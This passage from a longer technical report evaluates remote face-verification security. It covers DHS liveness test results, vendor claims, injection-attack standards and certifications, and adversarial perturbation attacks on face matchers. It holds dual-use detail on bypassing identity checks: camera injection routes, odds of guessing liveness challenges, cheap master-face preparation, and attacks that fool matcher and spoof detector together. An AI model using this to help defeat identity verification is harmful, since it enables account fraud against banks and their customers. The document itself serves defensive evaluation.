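Track 3 of the Remote Identity Validation Rally is a more recent comparison. Paravision (2026), one of the participants, reports that 645 volunteers took part and that DHS grouped the attacks into three classes by effort. Class A consists of printouts and screen replays, class B of masks and cut-out photos, and class C of attacks that need special hardware or more money.

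As in Track 1, each measure had a threshold and a stricter goal. The BPCER threshold was 5%. Every passive system met the limit on run time, and five of the six active systems had good satisfaction ratings, so the two error rates decided most of the outcomes. Biometric Update gives these counts:

| | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER threshold | 2 | 8 |
| Met the APCER threshold | 3 | 1 |
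| Met every threshold | 1 | 1 |

Most passive systems accepted genuine users at an acceptable rate but were poor at stopping attacks. Active systems more often stopped attacks well but refused too many genuine users. Vendors' choice of thresholds may explain some of this difference. A passive system that refuses very few genuine users could probably catch more attacks at a stricter setting, but a single pair of error rates doesn't show how many more.

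Only the passive system P9 (APCER 1.7%, BPCER below 0.5%) and the active system A5 (APCER 3.3%, BPCER 4.8%) met every threshold. A2, also active, stopped every attack but refused 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit. According to Paravision, the second-best passive system had an APCER eight times that of P9, or about 14%, and the other ten passive systems did no better.

Incode, another participant, explains that each of these APCERs is the figure for the worst attack subtype in the system's worst class, not an average. A system that stopped three subtypes completely and missed 13% of a fourth would get 13%. DHS's choice to publish this figure is harsh on vendors but right for security, because a criminal who finds the weak subtype will use only that one.

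Attacks that were harder to make weren't always harder to detect. Aware says that its passive system, P2, blocked all class C attacks. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that P2 still missed the APCER threshold. If both statements are right, the attacks that beat P2 came from the classes that are easier to make.

An earlier DHS test, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, had an even wider spread of false alarms. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the six active systems wrongly refused between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine presentations, and that none met the 3% benchmark. The test counted a failure to respond as an error only when the user was genuine, which is reasonable because an attacker gains nothing from a system that doesn't respond. Older users had significantly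 more refusals in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type, a difference that a laboratory with eight subjects could hardly have discovered.

### How vendors read the results

DHS published the Rally's results under aliases, and each vendor decides whether to reveal which alias is its own. Companies have claimed seven of the 18 entries. The owners of the other 11 have mostly said nothing, so press releases make the market look better than it is.

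IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims A5's result as its own. The published counts agree with the company's claim to be the only provider that met all thresholds for active detection, but not with its claim of "unmatched spoof resistance", because A2 and P9 both had lower APCERs than A5. The company amended its release a week later to refine the wording on attack detection.

Paravision says that P9 is its system and that it beat the best active system on both security and user experience. The second claim is true if A5 was the best active system, but A2 let no attack through. Paravision also describes P9 as about ten times faster, but its 2.3 seconds for P9 is the software's run time on an image, while the 23 seconds for the active system is the time a person needed for a whole transaction.

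Identy.io says A2 is its product. Its press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), cites a BPCER of 3.4% on Android phones as evidence that security had not reduced convenience. On iPhones the figure was about 6%, which is why A2 missed the threshold. The release also describes the product's liveness detection as "entirely passive", with no gestures, although the company entered it as active. In Track 3, DHS tested passive systems on samples it had collected beforehand and active systems on live users, including the capture process.

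The Rally is a poor basis for deciding whether active checks are better than passive ones, because an active system could control how the phone took the picture, whether or not it asked the user to do anything, while a passive system had to work with the images it received. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) points out that tests on stored samples are cheap and repeatable, and give every algorithm the same images. These tests can't measure what a better capture process would have contributed.

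### Why results don't carry over to new species

Three of these vendors also report iBeta tests with no missed attacks and no refused users: Paravision at Level 2, Identy.io at Levels 1 and 2, and Incode at Level 3. In the Rally, Paravision's system missed 1.7% of attacks of the type it detected least well, Identy.io's refused 6% of genuine iPhone users, and Incode's passive entry, P1, did not meet the APCER threshold. Incode says it retrained its models between the Rally and the iBeta test. That may explain the difference in its results, but the attacks, testers and volunteers also differed. ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce an attack detector's error rates, even in a similar test.

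Matching tests are more stable than attack tests because a laboratory can recruit a representative sample of users, and adding more people after that shouldn't change the error rates much. Testers have no comparable way to sample attacks. ISO/IEC estimates that today's materials already allow tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint, once testers vary the mixture, thickness, moisture, temperature and age. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to new materials.

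The way detectors learn makes this worse, because a network trained to detect photos and screens may rely on flatness and stripes, which a mask doesn't have. The network has learned to separate genuine faces from particular kinds of fake, so it can easily classify a new kind as genuine.

Researchers measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar attacks and conditions by leaving some out of its training. In a *leave-one-species-out* experiment, they train a detector on every attack species except one, test it on the missing one, and repeat this for each species. In a *cross-dataset* experiment, they train on one laboratory's pictures and test on another's, which changes the people, rooms and cameras, and sometimes the attacks.

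*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) reports that when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, accuracy fell to between 35% and 70% in most cases. Several models averaged about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on a test with equal numbers of genuine and fake faces. These were research networks trained on one dataset each, while commercial products are trained on more varied data.

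Larger networks already trained on huge general image collections do much better. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) adapts one by training a small number of additional weights. Its results use the *half total error rate* (HTER), the average of the share of attacks missed and the share of genuine faces refused. The average HTER was 3.74% when the network was trained on three of four standard datasets and tested on the fourth. Without the method's extra training objectives it was 3.97%, so most of the improvement over older detectors probably comes from the general-purpose network.

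*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) uses the same four datasets, training on three or, in a harder version, on two. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) trains on only one. All four datasets consist of printed photos and screen replays, so a good score shows that a detector works with unfamiliar cameras and rooms but is little evidence that it can detect masks.

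The only test of the context-predictive method on unseen species used withheld attack categories in the SiW-Mv2 dataset. The method's mean HTER was 3.36%, the lowest among the methods compared. The standard deviation across categories was 4.28%, larger than the mean, and error rates can't be negative, so some categories must have been much worse than average. For example, nine categories at 1.9% and a tenth at 16% would give about the same mean and spread. An HTER of 16% could mean that the detector refused 2% of genuine users and missed 30% of the attacks. Researchers already knew about these categories, and new ones keep appearing. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) adds a dataset of nylon masks for testing how well detectors generalise.

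Voice systems have the same weakness. *EchoFake* (2025) is a dataset that includes recordings replayed through loudspeakers, which is how a voice attack reaches a microphone. In its cross-dataset tests, three existing detectors had an average *equal error rate* of 48% under unfamiliar conditions. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms occur at the same rate, and guessing would give 50%.

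A later method, *ReplayFactor* (2026), reduced the equal error rate on EchoFake's unfamiliar conditions to 3.05%, from 11.86% for an earlier model. On a different replay dataset, however, it scored only about 40% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections and reaches 100% for a perfect detector. Collecting more of the same data is unlikely to close the gap. *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026) found that the variety of attack methods in the training data mattered more than the number of recordings. Detectors mostly did best on unfamiliar datasets after training on only about a fifth of the available recordings, and adding recordings made with the same generation methods could make them worse.

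## Testing attacks that bypass the sensor

Suppose a fraudster has a video of a bank's customer, and his laptop sends it to the bank's web page in place of the live camera picture. A presentation attack detector checks for traces of paper, screens or masks, and the video has none because a real camera filmed the customer's real face. The detector can therefore be right about the face and classify the video as genuine, even though the customer isn't in front of the laptop. A laboratory that only holds objects up to cameras doesn't test whether the system can detect this kind of attack.

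Carta, who edits the European specification for injection tests and its planned international successor, says attackers prefer injecting a video directly into the data path to showing it to the camera on a screen. Carta explains that good detectors easily recognise a screen and that filming one reduces image quality.

Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports on a talk by Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the testing company Ingenium Biometric Laboratories. He described presentation attack detection as "fairly mature", which is too favorable given that 14 of the Rally's 18 systems missed the APCER threshold. He also said injection attacks are probably harder to start but much easier to scale. Each mask attack needs a person to wear the mask, whereas software that has delivered one false video can deliver thousands.

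### Delivery method and injected medium

The *delivery method* (the standards' "injection attack method") is how an attacker replaces the camera's data. The *injected medium* (the standards' "injection attack instrument") is the false data.

ISO/IEC (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, divides delivery methods into two classes. The attacker either passes off a false camera as a real one, or lets the real camera work normally and swaps its data on the way to the software. Both are easier on a computer than on a phone. The draft also divides the media into three classes: unaltered recordings, altered recordings such as face swaps and morphs, and wholly artificial faces. An attacker can prepare an altered video in advance or generate it live while moving and talking.

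The draft defines an *attack type* as one delivery method combined with one species of medium. Two hypothetical products show why a test has to cover combinations. Product A ends the session when it recognises one kind of false camera, but it can't recognise a deepfake. If a laboratory sends ten kinds of deepfake through that camera, the product will refuse all ten because it recognises the camera. An attacker who finds another delivery method could use any of the ten. Product B detects deepfakes well but has no defence against any delivery method. It stops all ten deepfakes but accepts an ordinary recording of the customer, because the recording contains no manipulation to detect.

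The service's platform also determines which delivery methods are possible, and the type of check determines which media are useful. A still image may be enough for a service that takes a selfie, but not for one that asks for a head turn. Delivery can leave traces, such as a resolution that the expected camera wouldn't produce, so a detector may catch a video delivered one way and miss the same video delivered another way.

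### What each defence can prove

Before accepting the picture, an application can check the device and its own code for signs of a false camera, an emulator (a phone simulated on a computer), a modified operating system or tampering. Finding any of these is good evidence of an attack, or at least of an unusual device. An attack may still go undetected, because the application checks only for particular signs and runs on a machine that the attacker owns and can alter. A phone application can check more than a web page can, because it has more control over the camera and can read other sensors. For example, it can check whether the phone is moving as it would in somebody's hand.

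*Capture provenance* means evidence of which sensor took the picture. A camera could sign each image cryptographically, so that the server could verify its source and detect any later change. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected. Services can still encrypt the connection between the application and the server, but this wouldn't reveal a false video that reached the application before encryption. Even a camera's signature wouldn't show that it had filmed a live person, because the camera would also sign a picture of a mask.

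An unpredictable *challenge* tests whether somebody is producing the response now. It can be a random version of an active check, such as a head turn or a word to read out, or a command to the camera to change focus in a certain pattern. A prepared recording works only if it happens to contain the right response. If the server picks one of $k$ equally likely sequences and the attacker has a recording of one of them, the probability that at least one of $m$ attempts meets the challenge is

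$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{m}$$

With only two possible sequences (left then right, or right then left), an attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly on the first try. Five actions in random order give $5!=120$ sequences, so an attacker who gets ten tries has about an 8% chance. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that more than a hundred sequences can prevent attacks prepared in advance, but the service also has to limit retries because the attacker's chance of success grows with each one. The server should choose the sequence and encrypt it, since a phone's owner could read or change a sequence chosen on the phone.

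Live face swapping also defeats this defence, because the attacker performs the requested actions while the video shows the victim's face. A correct response is evidence that someone responded in time, but not that the face on screen was theirs.

*Media analysis* searches the image or sound for traces of manipulation, such as blur around the mouth and eyes or abrupt cuts in a synthetic voice. It works best on live manipulation, which tends to have many flaws, while an attacker who prepares a video in advance has time to remove them. It therefore complements unpredictable challenges, which force attackers to work live. The system can also ask the user to move an object in front of their face, which makes visible flaws more likely. Finding no traces is weaker evidence than finding some, because an unaltered recording has none and new software for generating fakes may leave traces that the detector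 was not trained to recognize.

Server-side checks use information from many sessions and apply rules that the attacker can't alter. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports that the company Argos Identity counts successful verifications from a single device and searches for duplicate faces. These checks can expose an attacker who reuses a phone or a face, even if each session looks perfect. In the same article, Filip Stiglic of the software company Innovatrics explains that its server weighs signals from the device, the image and the session together, "where the attacker cannot reach them". However, many of these signals originate on the attacker's own device, and the attacker can try to falsify them before they leave it.

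### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

France's cybersecurity agency has required penetration tests with injection attacks since 2021. Carta argues for a common test method because laboratories would otherwise develop their own test plans. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published such a method in November 2024 as the technical specification CEN/TS 18099.

That first edition is still current. Catalogues list versions numbered 2025 and 2026, but these are national adoptions. According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the Slovenian 2025 version is identical to the 2024 text. The Swedish version in SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) is also a first edition, with the same scope and number of pages. The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. After two years, around the end of 2026, CEN is due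 to ask its members whether to convert it into a full European Standard.

The specification covers only injection attacks, and it excludes the implementation of cryptography and any media that the system rejects for poor quality. Excluding cryptography is a large omission, because defences against the delivery of injected media usually depend on it. A laboratory can follow the specification completely without examining whether the product keeps its cryptographic keys safe.

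ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) proposes an international version with the same scope and, apart from a clause on volunteers' personal data, the same chapters. Its test plan starts with a *security target*, a document that describes the product, the threats considered and the defences. The developer may write it, but the laboratory must check that it covers all existing threats. The laboratory then chooses delivery methods and media, including some that the security target doesn't list.

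| Level | Species of media | Delivery methods | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

Persona (2026), an identity company, gives the same numbers of species and methods for the published specification. At Basic level, the developer only has to declare that the product meets a set of technical requirements, so a Basic result is no evidence of resistance to attack. At the higher levels, the person-days include writing the security target, making the media and writing the report, which leaves fewer days for attacks. Fifteen species and three delivery methods make 45 combinations, but a laboratory could meet both minimums by testing only 15 of them.

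To pass, a product must keep its error rate for genuine users close to the one stated in the security target, and preferably no higher than 15%, over at least 300 genuine transactions. It must also resist every attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation. Presentation attack tests often tolerate a small share of successes, but here a product fails if a single attack succeeds and the laboratory can repeat it. The ballot text therefore defines error rates only for genuine users.

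### How the laboratory rates a successful attack

The laboratory rates an attack by adding up marks for seven criteria: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometrics, and degree of supervision. It gives marks once for the effort of developing the attack and again for the effort of repeating it. A total below 10 gets no rating, 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Substantial, and 40 or more High. Attacks that only an organisation such as an intelligence agency could carry out count as "not practical".

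In an invented example, an expert (5 marks) needs 20 working days (6), specialised equipment (2) and public information (0) to develop an attack. A less skilled person (2) can then repeat it in a few hours (3) with ordinary equipment (0). The total is 18, so this is a Basic attack even though it took an expert four weeks to develop, and the product fails at both Substantial and High.

For an unattended face check, two of the seven criteria add no marks, because face pictures are easy to get and nobody is watching. An attack therefore needs a lot of time, skill, secret information or special equipment to reach 40 marks. If an attack reaches that score, a product evaluated at Substantial level still passes, and the laboratory treats the vulnerability as residual risk. A buyer who sees only "pass" won't know that a successful attack exists. The laboratory's report should describe the attack,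 but the developer decides whether to publish the report.

### The draft international standard

The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is not finished. The project began in January 2025, and the first working draft followed in April. The ballot text schedules publication for July 2027, but early in 2026 Allgrove estimated that the standard would need almost two more years to mature, slightly longer than that schedule allows. In July 2026, experts were still discussing a minimum list of delivery methods for it.

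The working draft keeps the European levels and pass rule, but its proposed scope no longer excludes media rejected for poor quality. Definitions remain contested. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports that Paravision has proposed a discussion group on gaps in how the industry defines and evaluates injection attacks.

### Three evaluations with no successful attack

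Three laboratories have tested commercial products against CEN/TS 18099 and found no successful attack. BixeLab tested IAD from Idemia PS (Biometric Update, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*), Ingenium tested iProov (Biometric Update, *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*), and CLR Labs certified Innovatrics.

| | Idemia, by BixeLab | Innovatrics, by CLR Labs | iProov, by Ingenium |
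|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Substantial | High | High, and Ingenium's own Level 4 |
| Published measure of effort | 900 attempts, 10 species | None | 40 days |
| Successful attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors on genuine users | 2 of 300 (0.67%) | 1.3% | 1.3% |

BixeLab tested Idemia's web capture software on Android and macOS devices with media that included deepfakes, face swaps, replays and morphs. The test consisted of 900 attempts, some of which may not have been attacks. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that BixeLab also ran 900 test scenarios on an Aware product, of which 600 were injection attacks, with ten attack species and four delivery methods. If the Idemia test had the same structure, 300 of its attempts were genuine transactions.

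If 600 attacks were spread evenly over Aware's 40 combinations, each combination would get 15. That is more than enough to find an attack that works every time. But an attack that works one time in 20 would have about a 46% chance of failing all 15 tries, and a criminal could still use it with software that retries automatically.

CLR Labs reported an APCER of 0% for the iOS version of Innovatrics's toolkit. The number of attacks tested isn't public, so the figure adds little to a "pass", although the High level implies at least 15 species and three methods. The certificate covers the iOS version, while Allgrove says that most injection attacks target Android. Carta, who directs CLR Labs, also edits the standard. That gives the laboratory unusual expertise, but it also means that the person running the business helped write the rules it applies.

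In 40 days, Ingenium's testers couldn't establish any working delivery method for iProov's product. Under the ballot text, a laboratory that can't deliver anything within the allotted time doesn't need to create the media. The result is therefore strong evidence for the product's defences against delivery, but possibly no evidence about whether its media analysis would recognise a deepfake if an attacker found a way to deliver one.

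The other two tests have the same uncertainty, because a count of zero successes doesn't show which defence stopped each attack. A laboratory could find out by switching off the delivery defences and attacking again. The rating method allows for this and gives extra marks to an attack that succeeds only when a critical defence is switched off.

The error rates for genuine users don't show a clear difference between the products either. If CLR Labs and Ingenium also ran 300 genuine transactions, a rate of 1.3% would mean four errors, compared with two for Idemia. Chance could easily produce that difference.

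BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) describes a test of FaceTec software "in close alignment with" CEN/TS 18099, but the test was smaller than the standard's Substantial level requires. It used four species of media instead of ten and 50 genuine transactions instead of 300, along with 48 attack transactions. The testers also tried several delivery methods and reviewed code, and found no successful exploit. The letter states that BixeLab's accreditation doesn't extend to this kind of test and that the results apply only to the listed versions and conditions. The letter counts "Retry Required" as a rejection when an attacker receives it. One genuine user also received a retry prompt, then passed.

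### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a team finds no attack that works, that shows only that it couldn't find one in the time it had, and Carta notes in slides on the test method that no system is invulnerable. Zero successes in 600 attacks would put the success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence only if the attacks were independent random draws from those that criminals will use. The laboratory chose the attacks, however, and many of them probably failed for the same reason.

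The result still justifies more confidence than there was before. Assume, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the product has an exploitable hole, and that a team working on a product with such a hole would need 40 days on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. The probability of missing an existing hole for $t$ days is then $e^{-t/40}$, and the probability that the hole exists after an unsuccessful search is

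$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-t/40}}{0.5\,e^{-t/40}+0.5}$$

The probability that the product has a hole falls from 50% to about 35% after 25 days of unsuccessful searching, and to about 27% after 40 days. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a hole takes 40 days to find on average. If the average were 400 days, a 40-day search would only reduce the probability to about 48%. Nobody knows the real average, so the number of days in a certificate means little without evidence of the team's skill, ideally its record of breaking similar products.

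A failed attack is also better evidence of security when the testers had access to the product's code. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports that the security firm Citadelo attacked Innovatrics' software for 16 days without source code or internal documents and failed to bypass it. A test like this resembles an outsider's attack, but the testers have to spend part of their time learning how the product works. A laboratory with access to the code can spend that time looking for vulnerabilities.

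Criminals have no deadline. Allgrove mentioned an online community of 45,000 users that shares information about injection attacks. If one in 100 of them spent a day attacking a product, that would be 450 days of work, and anyone who found a method could publish it for all the others.

Published results also tend to be favourable, because a vendor that fails can keep the report private, fix the vulnerability and submit the product again. The fix improves security, but because failed reports can stay private, outsiders can't work out how often a laboratory finds vulnerabilities. A laboratory's passes would be easier to interpret if it published its failure rate, without naming products.

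### Vendors' counts of injection attacks

Field reports describe steep growth in attacks that bypass the sensor. Carta cites increases of 200% in 2023, from the research firm Gartner, and 783% in 2024, from iProov. iProov (2026) reports 740% growth on iOS in 2025, again from its own data.

An increase of 740% means 8.4 times as many attacks, but it doesn't show how many there were to begin with. If most attacks target Android, the iOS figure may have started from a low base. iProov, which sells protection against these attacks, can count only those it detects among its own customers. A better detector or a large new customer would raise the count even if attacks were no more common, and the count would miss successful attacks that nobody noticed. Depending on the counting rule, one person with a script could account for thousands of attacks.

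Forecasts need similar care. Biometric Update's *Identomat proves IAD capability with High-level certification against CEN/TS 18099* cites a market report that Biometric Update co-published, which predicts 301 million injection attempts and more than 4 billion detection checks a year by 2028. That would be about one attack for every 13 checks, a very high rate for services whose users are mostly honest. Biometric Update's July article on standards gives the 4 billion as the number of attacks, apparently by mistake.

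The counts make it plausible that injection attacks are becoming more common, and the laboratories' accounts are consistent with this. But a bank can't estimate its risk from growth percentages alone. It needs to know how many injection attempts it receives per 1,000 applications and how many of them succeed.

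## Testing the matching network with computed perturbations

A fraudster who can replace the camera's data can send either a video of the victim or his own selfie with an adversarial perturbation, a set of computed changes that raise the selfie's score against the victim's licence photo. A person looking at the picture may not notice the changes. The software runs as written but gives the wrong score for that input.

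Tiny changes to an image can be enough because there are so many of them. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that shifting one number by one level, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 0.00001 (an invented figure). Shifting them all by one level then adds about 0.38, which would raise a stranger's score from 0.44 to 0.82. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but measured results are roughly this size.

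### Impersonation and evasion

Let $x$ be the probe image, $f(x)$ its embedding, $r$ the reference embedding, $s$ the comparison score and $\tau$ the threshold. The tester chooses a set $B_\epsilon(x)$ of images into which the attacker may turn $x$, where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. In *impersonation*, $x$ shows someone other than the owner of $r$, and an attack exists if

$$\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} s\big(r,f(x')\big)>\tau$$

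In *evasion*, also called dodging, $x$ shows the true owner, and an attack exists if

$$\min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} s\big(r,f(x')\big)\le\tau$$

The set might contain every image whose numbers each differ from the original's by at most $\epsilon$ levels. It might instead limit the total change, or allow edits to age, expression or lighting. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) use equivalent definitions in *RobFR*, a software library for such tests. They report the *attack success rate*, the share of image pairs for which an attack reverses the decision.

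As in the search for wolves, failing to find a successful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. Every measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on the true vulnerability within the permitted set of perturbations, and an upper limit requires a mathematical proof.

At a bank, impersonation lets an attacker open somebody else's account, whereas a customer who evades a match with his own licence is just refused. Evasion matters to services that search for duplicate faces, because a person who has already opened an account or been banned could enrol again. Much of the research measures evasion, often because it aims to protect people's photos from surveillance, so its success rates are not fraud rates.

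### What a test has to declare

Two robustness figures are comparable only if the tests made the same assumptions about the attacker. At least five need stating:

| Assumption | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has only other networks to practise on | Knows the network and its defences |
| Queries to the target | None | Unlimited |
| What the target returns | Accept or refuse | The exact score |
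| Size of change | Too small to see | Visible, but the face keeps its identity |
| Camera | The change must survive a real camera | A digital file goes straight to the software |

An attack is *white-box* if the attacker knows the network's parameters and *black-box* otherwise. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, doubt that white-box attacks are realistic, because developers seldom release their parameters. Their doubt is reasonable for a matcher on a bank's server, but not for one that uses a publicly released network or runs inside an app on the attacker's phone.

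Attackers may also need very few queries. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) attacked CompareFaces, Amazon's commercial face-matching service. They generated faces that look like someone other than the target but that the service matches to the target. After the service returned scores for a single batch of 100 pictures, over 93% of their attacks succeeded at its default threshold. The pictures were fixed in advance, so a monitor that looks for gradually improving attempts would have found none.

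A limit on failed logins doesn't stop an attacker from preparing an attack beforehand if they can buy access to the same matching service. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports that preparing faces that match many people cost at most $100, and that these faces then did better than zero-effort impostors within 5 to 30 login attempts.

A change that has to pass through a camera is harder to get right because light, angle and focus all alter it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a computed patch caused the network it was optimised for to misidentify people in 63% to 66% of video frames. A second network, for which the patch was not optimised, misidentified people in 92% to 96% of frames. One would expect the patch to work better on the first network. With only ten people in the test, the result may reflect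 a weakness of the second network more than the quality of the patch. Causing a network to misidentify someone is also easier than making it match them to one chosen victim.

### The deployed threshold

Testers often use a much looser threshold than a bank would. *Adv-TGD* (2026) measures impersonation of networks that the attacker can't access. In its tests, an older perturbation method succeeded in 41.41% of attempts on average, but 4.31% of unaltered faces also matched the target. That is about 130 times FIDO's stricter limit of 1 in 3,000 for false accepts, so we can't assume the method would succeed as often against a product that meets the limit.

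Amazon's service shows how much the threshold can matter. Over 93% of the generated faces exceeded its default confidence score of 0.8, but at most 13.7% exceeded 0.99, according to Kim and colleagues. Requiring 0.99 would therefore stop most of these attacks, but it would also reject more genuine users and could still let through about one attack in seven, which is a lot.

A loose threshold can make impersonation easier than evasion. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as the harder of the two, but in their white-box tests with the strongest attack, it needed a smaller change than evasion for 14 of 15 networks. They had set each threshold for the best overall accuracy on a public benchmark. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and evasion easier, so it could easily reverse this result.

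### Success plotted against permitted change

A single success rate also hides how strong the attack was. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, tested seven current networks against evasion at a threshold with an FMR of 1%. Their attack, BoundStyle, uses an image generator to edit a face's age, pose or lighting, with a limit on how far the edit may move in the generator's internal space. For one of the networks, a ResNet, the share of 216 same-person pairs that still matched was:

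| Limit on the edit | Ordinary network | Network trained to resist |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% |

A vendor could truthfully report that the ordinary network withstood 94% of attacks or 40%, depending on the perturbation limit, so a fair comparison requires results for the whole series of limits. The series should end before the edited faces stop looking like their owners. At a limit of 3, people also became much worse at verifying the identity in the edited pictures, so a matcher's failures there are little evidence of a fault in the matcher.

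### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many defences are less effective once the attacker takes them into account. The clearest figures come from another network in the same study, a RepVGG, under an attack called DiffPrivate at its largest setting. Without a defence, 38.0% of pairs still matched. After the researchers trained the network to resist attacks, 88.9% matched when they computed the attack on the old network, but only 50.0% matched when they computed it on the new one. The defence's gain against an attacker who accounts for it was therefore 12 percentage points, rather than 51.

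In an *adaptive* evaluation, the tester designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. This is the most important requirement, because otherwise a vendor can get an excellent result just by changing something the attack relied on. The tester should also try several attacks. One defence, DiffPure, cleans each picture with an image generator before the comparison. It raised the share of pairs that matched by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but lowered that share by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Neither attack was adapted to DiffPure, so even these figures may overstate how well it works.

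Testers have for years overestimated defences because they used weak attacks. When Yang and colleagues compressed each image before matching it, the simplest impersonation attack needed a change three times as large as the strongest did (2.00 against 0.67 on their scale). A laboratory that ran only the simplest attack would have greatly overrated compression as a defence.

### Transfer from other networks

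An attacker without access to the target can compute a perturbation on their own network and hope it also works on the target. How well it transfers depends on both networks and on the attack. *Adv-TGD* reports success rates from 13% to 64% for an older method across four target networks and two sets of faces.

Shapira and colleagues measure how well each attack transfers by dividing its success rate on unfamiliar networks by its success rate on the network for which it was computed. On one dataset the ratio was 0.76 for BoundStyle and 0.43 for DiffPrivate. Against one target, a transformer network, DiffPrivate left 49% of pairs matching when the attacker had access to the network, and 90% to 97% when the attack was transferred from more traditional convolutional networks. Because BoundStyle transfers much better, a laboratory that used only DiffPrivate would have overestimated the protection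 gained by keeping the network secret. The older benchmark found that attacks transfer best between networks of similar design. A tester should therefore include a source network that resembles the product's, particularly if the developer started from a public one.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, offer a method that takes less work. A tester can run a fixed set of perturbed faces, prepared in advance, on any system without access to its network, and run it again after each update to check whether the product has become worse. But a fixed set can't be adapted to a defence, and a vendor who has the pictures can train on them, so a good score is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed adaptive attack.

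### The whole pipeline

Most academic tests give the network faces that are already cropped. A real product first has to find the face in the picture, crop it and resize it, and each step can spoil a perturbation. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, computed evasion attacks on a known network and varied the software that locates the face. When the attacker and the system used the same software, 99% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. When they used different software, the success rate fell to as low as 22%.

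This effect is unreliable. Many other mismatches left the success rate above 90%, and Croft and colleagues recovered up to 27% in transfer by computing the perturbation for several kinds of preprocessing at once. A tester may overstate the risk by attacking only the bare network, or understate it by sending unadapted attacks through the full product.

The test should also include the product's attack detectors. If 60% of perturbed images match the victim and 10% pass the detector, the share that does both could be anything from 0 to 10%. It would be 6% if the two outcomes were independent, but an attacker would look for images that do both. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2024) describes an attack designed to defeat the matcher and a presentation attack detector together, and reports that it did better than attacks aimed at the matcher alone.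 A bank therefore needs to know the share of attack attempts that end in "accept", measured on complete transactions.

### Training on attacks, and what it costs

*Adversarial training* is the best-established defence. During training, the developer repeatedly looks for the perturbation that does the most damage and then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. With $w$ for the network's parameters, $\eta_i$ for the perturbation of training image $x_i$, $y_i$ for the person it shows and $L$ for the size of the error, the aim is

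$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\eta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(f_w(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The developer's outer minimization contains the attacker's problem, the inner maximization. Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so developers use a quick, imperfect attack.

In 2020, adversarial training resisted attacks well but reduced accuracy far too much. Yang and colleagues found that, under one standard white-box attack, changing each pixel value by 0.8 to 1.4 levels was enough to impersonate half the targets on 15 ordinary networks. The two best-performing training methods raised that to about 10 levels. But their accuracy on unaltered images was only 91.3% and 91.0%, compared with about 99.6% for networks protected by simple image filters. They made roughly 22 times as many errors on honest users and ordinary strangers, which is too many for a bank to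 accept. Four other versions were even less accurate, at 85.0% to 88.9%.

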